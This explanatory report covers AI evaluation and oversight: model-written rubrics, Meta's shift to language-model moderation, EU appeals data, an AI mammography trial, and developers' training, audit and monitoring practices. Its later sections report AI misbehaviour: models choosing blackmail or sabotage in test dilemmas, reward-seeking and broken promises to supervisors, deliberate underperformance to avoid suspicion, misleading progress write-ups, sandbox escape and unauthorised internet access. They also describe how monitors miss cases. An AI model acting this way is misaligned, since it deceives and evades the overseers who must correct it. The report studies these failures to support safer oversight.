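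A rubric that ranks answers well may still be a poor target for training. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) changes answers to raise or lower their score under one rubric, then checks whether their score under another rubric changes in the same direction. The test used questions from HealthBench, with rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and two other models. Changes that lowered the score under the models' rubrics usually lowered it under the experts' rubrics too, but changes that raised it under the models' rubrics barely raised it under the experts'. But Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model on Rubricon's rubrics and raised its score under physicians' rubrics by 20.5%. Perhaps model-written rubrics can improve a weak model but help little with answers that are already good, like those from GPT-5.6 in the first study. The training experiment had no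 comparison model trained on physicians' rubrics, so it didn't measure how much better those would have been.

### Correcting a rubric with expert writing

Model-written criteria can also wrongly favour a model's text over an expert's. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from published computer science papers and had models write a replacement of about the same length. When GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two versions without a rubric, they preferred the model's section in 64% to 85% of cases. With model-written rubrics, the model's section won every time. Training on those scores would have taught a model to write less like the experts.

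The rubrics had listed the paper's claims, methods and results, and rewarded sections for mentioning as many as possible. Good authors deliberately leave much of this out of a given section, so their sections lost points. Li and colleagues corrected the problem with sections from only 13 papers, eight for revision and five for checking. Another model revised the instructions for writing rubrics, using cases where human text had scored too low. On the five papers used for checking, the average score of human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of model sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new criteria rewarded careful selection and economy. Nobody had to write criteria by hand, because the researchers assumed that the published text was better.

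That assumption could lead the rubrics to reward any trait that distinguishes people from models, whether or not it makes the writing better. Well-written human papers scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's text, while weak ones scored only 0.37 above it, which suggests that the rubrics measure quality to some extent. In a blind test, readers preferred sections from a model trained on such rubrics to those from the untrained version by 16 to 2, but the readers were the researchers themselves. When the researchers applied the method to fiction, the trained model's sentences averaged 27 words, against 17 in the human originals, so the rubrics had failed to capture an obvious difference in style.

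### What people still supply

People's role in this work seems to be shrinking from writing criteria to supplying examples and corrections. The methods that most improved agreement with human judgements used people's choices between answers or their published writing. A rubric written by hand usually covers one task, while a collection of examples can help produce criteria for thousands. But someone still has to choose good examples, and for a new kind of work there may be no record of expert practice to learn from.

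People also contribute by deciding what a test should measure. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had an AI agent build tests for other AI agents. The agent used Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model that isn't among the strongest. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on a test the agent designed alone, which left almost no room to measure progress. On a test of judging replies to peer reviewers, it scored 83 when a person had described the aim in one sentence, and 66 when a person had supplied a detailed plan and selected sources. These results come from single runs. Because the person provided the plan and sources together, it's also unclear which helped more.

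Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the rubrics their method produces, which they expect to take far less time than writing rubrics from scratch. They point out that good rubrics can differ greatly between fields, and that faults in model answers become subtler as models improve. Experts who review a draft may overlook what it omits, because a missing criterion is harder to notice than a wrong one. They may also defer to the draft, as the crowd workers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels mostly did. They should therefore write down the essential requirements before reading it.

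## Field evidence from content moderation and breast screening

A benchmark measures how well a model judge does on cases researchers chose, but in everyday use the cases keep changing and mistakes affect real people. Social media companies and breast screening programmes have both moved some judgements from people to AI on a large scale. Screening programmes can later find out about many of the cancers they missed, whereas social media companies mostly have to check a decision by asking someone else to judge the same post.

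### The path of a post

Automated systems scan posts on Facebook and Instagram for violations of the Community Standards, the rules for what people may publish set by Meta, which owns both platforms. The systems remove some posts themselves, while others go to human reviewers, many of whom work for outside firms such as Accenture, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains. Users also report posts, but reviewers don't read every report. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), Meta decided which posts got no human review partly by how likely they were to pose a serious threat and how many people were likely to see them. The company would not disclose how many reports went without human review.

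A user who loses a post or an account can appeal to Meta. In the EU, the user can also go to an independent dispute settlement body or a court. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review difficult cases and advise on policy, hears only a tiny fraction of disputes.

Language models are now taking over much of the work of applying the rules. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to keeping people in charge of writing the rules, training and testing the systems, and making the most consequential decisions. Its examples of such decisions are final decisions on appeals against account closures, and reports to law enforcement. They don't include appeals over a single post.

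### Meta's switch to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside firms. It planned to introduce the systems over several years, each only after it consistently outperformed existing methods. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which a review team had caught.

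By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times story summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports expected savings of billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost was the motive and cites quality instead.

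Half of the requests for human review is much less than half of all moderation, because older automated systems already decided many cases without a person. If those systems decided 50 of every 100 cases and language models decided half of the remaining 50, people would still decide 25. If language models decided 90% of the remaining 50, people would decide five.

### What Meta's 13% figure leaves out

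Meta's main evidence for the change is a comparison with human reviewers. In a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), the company says its newer systems make 13% fewer enforcement mistakes on average than people and find 10% more actual violations. Both numbers are relative, so if people correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100, and a mistake means a wrong removal, the new systems would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87. The share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to about 92%.

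The statement doesn't identify who decided which verdicts were mistakes. Before deployment, Meta generally compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so the reference labels probably came from its own staff. That comparison is a sensible way to test whether a system applies Meta's rules as Meta intends. But experienced reviewers may share a blind spot, such as slang from a country where none of them has lived. The language models may have the same blind spot, because Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions.

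An average can also hide a decline in some languages. Suppose 90% of posts are in English and 10% are in other languages, and people make mistakes on 10% of each. A new system makes mistakes on 8% of the English posts and 15% of the others. Its overall mistake rate is

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%

This is exactly 13% lower than the human rate, although users who post in other languages now face 50% more mistakes. Meta published the figure without a breakdown that would rule this out, and it does not describe which cases it tested. A random sample would contain mostly easy posts, and a simple count of mistakes gives a wrongly hidden comment the same weight as the loss of a business account.

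It is also unclear which model the figure describes. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but by June it had told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta gave the same two percentages in June and in November, though a new model should be validated on a new sample.

Meta also publishes a measure of wrong removals for its platforms as a whole. *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of posts Meta removed or otherwise acted on that broke the rules. People label a sample of these posts. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. The table shows the results.

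| | Third quarter of 2025 | End of the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | more than 90% | around 91% |
| Instagram | more than 87% | around 92% |

The earlier figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the later ones from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Wrong removals didn't become more common overall while language models were taking over review work, and they seem to have become rarer on Instagram, which is some evidence against a general collapse in quality. Still, roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. The figures also combine every enforcement method and every language, and they cover only posts that Meta acted on, so they don't measure how many violations it missed.

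The human labels behind such figures can shift too. To estimate how common violations are, Meta has people label samples of what users see. On Instagram, the estimated share of views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent rise to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work.

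In the same report, Meta announced that it would use AI to help make these estimates in its next reports. In the following report, Meta credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Better enforcement may well explain the drop, but a change in measurement could explain part of it. If similar models remove posts and count the violations that remain, they will tend to miss the same violations in both steps.

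### Employees' accounts and staff cuts

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the automated systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half and that affected users had few ways to get a decision corrected. One employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case, even for people who know someone at Meta.

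These accounts and Meta's 13% figure could both be true, as the example with two languages shows. The accounts are weak evidence of how often the systems fail, because employees who deal with complaints see many more failures than successes and may have a personal interest in the jobs at stake. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of Meta accounts in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, but the rise could partly reflect more people reporting takedowns to the group. The count also doesn't show how many of the takedowns were mistakes.

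The Oversight Board's co-chairs had raised some of the same concerns in March. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the new systems could improve moderation in less widely used languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. But they warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results so outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

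Meta introduced the new systems while it was cutting staff, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the internet rights advocacy group APC, notes that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included people from its integrity teams, who work on abuse and manipulation. If appeals now take longer, the cause may be the staff shortage rather than the quality of the models. A company could have introduced the same models and kept enough staff to correct their mistakes.

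TikTok is making a similar change. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026, it announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, according to RMIT University's *The Repost* (2026).

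The 97% figure understates the human contribution. The remaining share could still be more than five million videos in three months, and may include many that were hardest for the automated systems to judge. The figure also excludes every video that a moderator watched and decided to keep. Like Meta's count of extra violations, it does not measure how many removals were wrong.

### Appeals in the EU

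The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. Under Article 20, platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The rule applies only to complaints, so a platform can still remove a post without human involvement. Automated systems now make half of all moderation decisions without human control, according to European Commission data in heise online's *50 million times right*.

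The law therefore requires people to remain part of the complaint process, however capable the model is, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone judges the post independently. A reviewer who sees the model's decision first may simply accept it, as crowd workers often accepted GPT-4's suggested labels.

Users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of them. This matches the figure of almost 50 million reversals in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

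The overturned share is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, because users mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. Uncontested decisions probably contain a smaller share of mistakes, but many people never complain, so platforms must have left some mistakes in place. The totals also combine automated and human decisions, so they can't show whether AI or people made more mistakes.

The totals amount to about 226,000 complaints a day across all platforms, which gives a rough idea of how much staff time human review would take. At one minute per complaint, about 470 people working eight-hour days could handle them. At ten minutes, it would take about 4,700 people. Large platforms can therefore afford a quick look at every complaint, but a careful reading that takes in the surrounding conversation would be much more expensive.

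Users can take unresolved disputes to independent bodies, which dealt with more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025. Users won 52% of the closed cases. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, has judged platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. Like the internal complaints, these cases are a small and unrepresentative sample.

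An outside reviewer also needs to see the content the platform judged. In most disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide it, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Reviewers were available, but without the content they could not independently assess whether the suspension was justified.

The EU is still trying to improve both the complaint systems and the data. On 30 November 2026, it accepted legally binding commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and handling complaints, and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Two days later, officials met platforms to discuss the quality of their moderation data. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under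 the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions inconsistencies in how platforms report their decisions, so comparisons between companies remain unreliable.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and decide whether to call her back for further tests. A trial reported by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026 randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms, but a person still made every decision to call a woman back.

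This arrangement saves work because most mammograms score below 10. If one in ten gets the top score, 100 women require 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. In an earlier report on the trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found a 44% reduction.

The researchers then waited to see which women developed interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that found nothing and the next screening. The table shows the results for about 53,000 women in each group.

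| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row shows the sensitivity of the screening, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. With AI support, it is 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. About 1.5% of the women without cancer in each group had a false alarm, so the AI group didn't find more cancers simply by calling back many more healthy women.

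Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but this difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support would not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and the result met that test. The trial is good evidence that the programme can save nearly half of the reading work without missing many more cancers, and weaker evidence that it misses fewer with AI support.

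Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so the drop in interval cancers added only two percentage points.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer at the favourable end of the plausible range. Without the extra detection, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden at least until the next screening. Finding a dangerous cancer that early could save a woman's life. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed her, and finding those only leads to unnecessary treatment. A longer follow-up could help distinguish the dangerous cancers from the harmless ones.

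The trial also can't show whether screening still needs the remaining radiologist. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test letting the program clear the low-risk ones alone. Radiologists may have caught cancers that the program scored as low-risk, or their reading may have added little. The trial can't separate the value of the program's score from that of its marks on the images either. It tested one program in one country, and results might differ in screening programmes with other equipment or less experienced radiologists.

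### Later outcomes and second opinions

The Swedish researchers could make a fair comparison because randomisation made the two groups of women alike apart from how the programme read their mammograms. Meta compared its systems with people in internal tests, then changed its models, staffing and workflows at about the same time. Even a sound test before deployment would not show how the new models, staffing and workflows performed together afterwards.

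Screening also has a check that doesn't depend on a second reading of the same image. When radiologists call a woman back, further tests such as a biopsy usually settle whether she has cancer. When they miss a dangerous tumour, it often causes symptoms later. This check is imperfect, since a pathologist has to interpret the biopsy and nobody can observe what an early cancer would have done without treatment. But a program can't improve its results just by copying the radiologists' habits, because tumours they both miss will still appear among the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

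No later event reveals whether a deleted joke was hateful, so somebody has to read it again, decide what the writer meant and apply the rule. Another reviewer can catch a careless mistake, and someone who knows the language can explain a phrase the first reader misunderstood. But when careful people read the joke differently, a third opinion adds a vote without settling whether the joke was hateful. As with the hate speech annotations, the result also depends on whose reading the rule favours.

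In some moderation cases, later events help show whether a decision was right. If a system fails to block a fake login page, accounts may be stolen, and an owner who regains access can confirm the theft. Meta also reports that its AI reduced user reports of accounts impersonating the most targeted celebrities by over 80%. This is better evidence than agreement with reviewers, though users may file fewer reports for other reasons. Meta's most persuasive results are therefore about fraud and impersonation, whereas its employees complain about how nuance and political speech are handled, where later events seldom show which decision was right.

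Supervisors of AI agents face the same difference. If an agent deletes a database, someone will probably notice the loss whatever the model judge decided. If it writes a slightly misleading summary, the reader may never find out, so the supervisor would need someone to check the summary against its sources. A developer could therefore use outcome data to justify automating supervision for the first kind of failure, but would still need people to check samples regularly for the second.

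Meta could get closer to the Swedish design by randomly assigning similar posts to language models or human reviewers. Independent people fluent in each language could then judge a sample without knowing whether a model or a person had made the original decision. They would need to judge both removed posts and posts that stayed up, and report mistakes separately by language and type of rule. Where either verdict was defensible, they could report a range, as Nakamura and colleagues did for ambiguous speeches. Unlike an average of 13%, such a trial would show whether the models make fewer mistakes than people in Bangla or Turkish as well as in English.

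## How AI developers divide supervision between people and models

Anthropic and OpenAI, like Meta, have people write the rules and let models apply them to most cases. Their models also apply the rules during training, where each verdict affects how the trained model behaves. The table covers the stages from writing the standard to releasing the model.

| Step | What models do | What people do |
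|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Contribute to the text | Lead the writing |
| Producing training examples | Write, revise and filter them | Design the procedure and find out why it fails |
| Grading during training | Score answers and actions | Design the graders and look for flaws in them |
| Auditing before release | Run test scenarios and score the results | Check samples and bring in outside assessors |
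| Monitoring in use | Read the activity and raise alerts | Investigate the serious alerts |
| Deciding on release | Supply test results | Review the evidence and decide |

### From preference labels to written principles

Chatbots first learned what people wanted from human comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked several model answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

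P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give answers with high scores. So a limited set of human labels could guide training on any number of new answers, but the reward model had to extrapolate when scoring answers unlike the ones people had ranked.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced many human labels with 16 written principles. A model used the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A model then used them to choose the less harmful answer in each of about 183,000 pairs, which would have taken people about 3,000 hours at a minute per pair. The researchers still used about 135,000 human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful.

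Written principles are also easier to change, since a developer can edit a sentence and have the model redo the labels. But like the detailed guidelines for hate speech, they give more influence to whoever writes them and less to the contractors, whose varied opinions shaped the older labels.

The text has since become much longer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic treats it as the final authority, so all other guidance and training should agree with it. According to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), it runs to about 20,000 words, and the company uses it both when models learn from example answers and when they learn from scores. Both lead authors are people, but Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also list several Claude models as authors, so people no longer write the standard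 alone.

Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's guidance for Claude relied on explicit principles, while the new one asks for more judgement about the situation. This leaves more to the model that applies it. A ban on a certain kind of instruction is fairly easy to check, but a grader deciding whether honest criticism was needlessly harsh has to make a judgement that the text doesn't settle.

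### Training examples that models write

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to turn such a standard into training data with very little human labelling. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases on average.

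As a first remedy, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and a model judge selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced the harmful actions only to 15%. Filtering with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training worked worse, probably because that model was poor at recognising proper behaviour in this setting.

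The transcripts became far more useful when the assistant also discussed its values and the reasons for its choice. To produce them, the researchers added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then removed the instructions before training. A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Claude wrote the scenarios, answered them, and then rewrote each answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution.

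| Training examples | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None of those below | 22% |
| Assistant behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Assistant behaves well and gives ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewriting | about 1% |

The judge in the first attempt checked that the assistant avoided the harmful action, as the researchers had instructed, but the examples it approved didn't teach the model much. Models did nearly all the writing and filtering in these experiments, while people wrote most of the constitution, designed the procedure and worked out what was missing from the examples.

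In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

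Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer therefore has to keep some tests out of training to be able to tell whether a better score means better behaviour.

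Other evidence is less encouraging about how well such training generalizes. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs with one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. After further training in reasoning, the two models scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests.

These results don't directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training carried over to new situations and some did not. The two companies used different models and documents, and Anthropic's documents described a specific character in detail. OpenAI calls its results early and thinks other versions of this training might carry over better. But a developer can't assume that a model will follow a written standard in a new setting because it learned to follow it in another. Someone has to notice that the setting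 is new and arrange a test for it. Anthropic discovered such a gap with Claude 4, whose safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats even as users were starting to let the models act on their own.

### Models that learn to please their grader

During reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict can train a model to repeat whatever produced it, whereas a wrong verdict from a monitor affects one case. Suppose a model uses a trick on 1% of its tasks, and an automated grader always accepts the trick but makes no other mistakes, so it is wrong 1% of the time. If training rewards the trick until the model uses it on half of its tasks, the same grader is wrong 50% of the time. A validation sample from before training would still give an error rate of 1%, so people need to check new samples as training goes on. The same applies if the fault is in the rubric rather than the grader.

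Besides individual tricks, a model may learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

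The researchers separated the two by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy read the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although they couldn't finish the task without it. The measure of reward-seeking is

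grader gap = share of broken promises if the grader rewards completion − share if the grader rewards honesty

The researchers tested two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Each percentage in the table is based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
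| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise almost as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. The copy that learned the grader rewards honesty kept its promise most of the time, even though it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The model's honesty therefore depended on what it expected to earn a good score.

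The trend also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, where later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's preferences changed much less. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

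The experiment used invented beliefs and versions of a 2025 model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often released models break promises. It is stronger evidence of what training can do when nobody corrects for it. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from the system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's report on the model's test results. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

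*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* warns that punishing bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader currently dislikes. Even a flawless grader wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model might behave differently where it expects no grading. Replacing model graders with people wouldn't solve it either, since a model could learn to please people too. But people can add a check that the model hasn't learned to satisfy, such as a close reading of how it reached a high score.

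Misleading reports can also deceive model reviewers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups convinced a reviewing model that they had achieved something they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Reviewers' scores were sometimes only weakly related to real progress, partly because agents that cheated and exaggerated got less done. These are one researcher's experiences rather than a measured error rate, but they suggest that a grader should check the work itself and not rely on the agent's description.

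### Audits before release

Before release, developers look for harmful behaviour that training caused or failed to remove. Anthropic's tools automate much of this work. Petri places a model in test scenarios and examines its behaviour, and its second version added 70 scenarios. Bloom generates tests for a behaviour the researcher chooses, such as flattery. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Bloom does this without reference labels. This saves a lot of annotation but does not establish whether Bloom's scores match human judgement.

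When Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025, it reported how closely 11 model judges matched human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With so few transcripts, the plausible range for the best judge's correlation is about 0.7 to 0.9, and picking the best of 11 on the same transcripts somewhat inflates the reported figure.

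A rank correlation also ignores how strict the judge is. If people score four transcripts 2, 4, 6 and 8 for harmfulness and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect. But if a developer investigates every transcript that scores 5 or more, two would be investigated using the people's scores and none using the judge's. The check on Bloom supports using it to compare models or to choose which transcripts people should read first. It is weaker support for relying on Bloom alone to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

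Another way to test an audit is to hide a known problem in a model. Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company openly, and its audit methods caught them. Such a test gives a clear answer without human labels because the researchers know which models they tampered with. A model that hides its intentions would be harder to catch. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Recognising tests weakens both automated and human audits.

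Developers also bring in people from outside. Under a programme OpenAI announced in November 2026, staff from four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors are useful mainly because they are independent, which a model judge under OpenAI's control would not be, however capable it was.

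### Monitoring and the cases that reach people

Once a model is in use, it produces far more than people could read. By March 2026, OpenAI had spent five months using GPT-5.4 to monitor the AI agents that write code for its employees. The monitor had processed tens of millions of work sessions, including the agents' written reasoning, according to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026). About 1,000 conversations, or about seven a day across the company, triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to human reviewers. Many of these came from staff who were deliberately testing the system, and no conversation triggered the highest level of alert.

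According to LLMBase, the monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the monitor catches misbehaviour employees tend to overlook. The result would also be uncertain if there were few cases. For example, a monitor that misses 10% of such cases would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time.

Random samples don't help much in finding what a monitor misses when failures are rare. If a monitor misses one serious case in every 100,000 sessions, it will miss 200 in 20 million, but a person who reads 1,000 random sessions has only a 1% chance of seeing one. Developers can instead plant failures and count how many the monitor catches. OpenAI now tests its monitoring with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits real internal activity. However, planted cases only cover failures that someone has thought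 of.

By October 2026, OpenAI had placed several automated layers in front of its human reviewers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists them in order: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond last. Each layer reduces the human workload, but people may never see a case that an early layer wrongly dismisses.

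Automated monitoring also takes computing power. One of OpenAI's monitoring systems checks every token, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models after an incident in July 2026. During a security test, an unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model because people at OpenAI had underestimated what it could do and decided that it didn't need a monitor.

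In September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. This account comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* from November 2026.

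OpenAI has since automated part of the response. If the monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and the system stops the job without waiting for them. Staff can also order a stop through a central system, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. Automation suits this decision because the rule is clear and a false alarm wastes only some training time. Automatically suspending a customer's account would be harder to justify, because the evidence may be ambiguous and a mistake harms someone else.

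After releasing a model, OpenAI uses both AI agents and human checks to look for users who may be planning cyberattacks, developing biological weapons or copying its models. Inside the company, an automated reviewer examines risky actions by coding agents and refers them back to the employee using the agent. That employee knows the purpose of the task but may be in a hurry to finish it.

Users also provide human judgement without being asked. In a method from OpenAI, models read real conversations and look for signs in users' reactions that an answer didn't help. A user who keeps rephrasing a question, for example, has in effect marked the earlier answers as poor. The method can uncover failures that developers didn't think to test for, and sometimes ones that users didn't notice. But a satisfied reaction doesn't prove that an answer was right, since a user may be happy with bad medical advice.

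### Reviews before release

OpenAI divides a model's path into research, use by employees and release to the public. Before each move to the next stage, the model and the safeguards around it have to pass a safety review. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Before employees use the model, OpenAI tests how well it behaves and how easily a monitor can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests replay records of real coding work. Employees then use the model in their daily work, where it can access the internet, internal messages and the company's code.

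Public release requires further tests, and outside organisations also examine the most capable models. Staff re-examine the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at every stage, and that a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them. The advisory group also decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree about it.

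OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for a similar check on training itself. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The aim is a safety case, an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working towards this and acknowledges that its arguments are not yet that rigorous.

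These reviews can affect what OpenAI releases. In September, the company concluded that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules, explained in its *Path to Astra*, therefore required stronger safeguards. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* that the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month over safety concerns.

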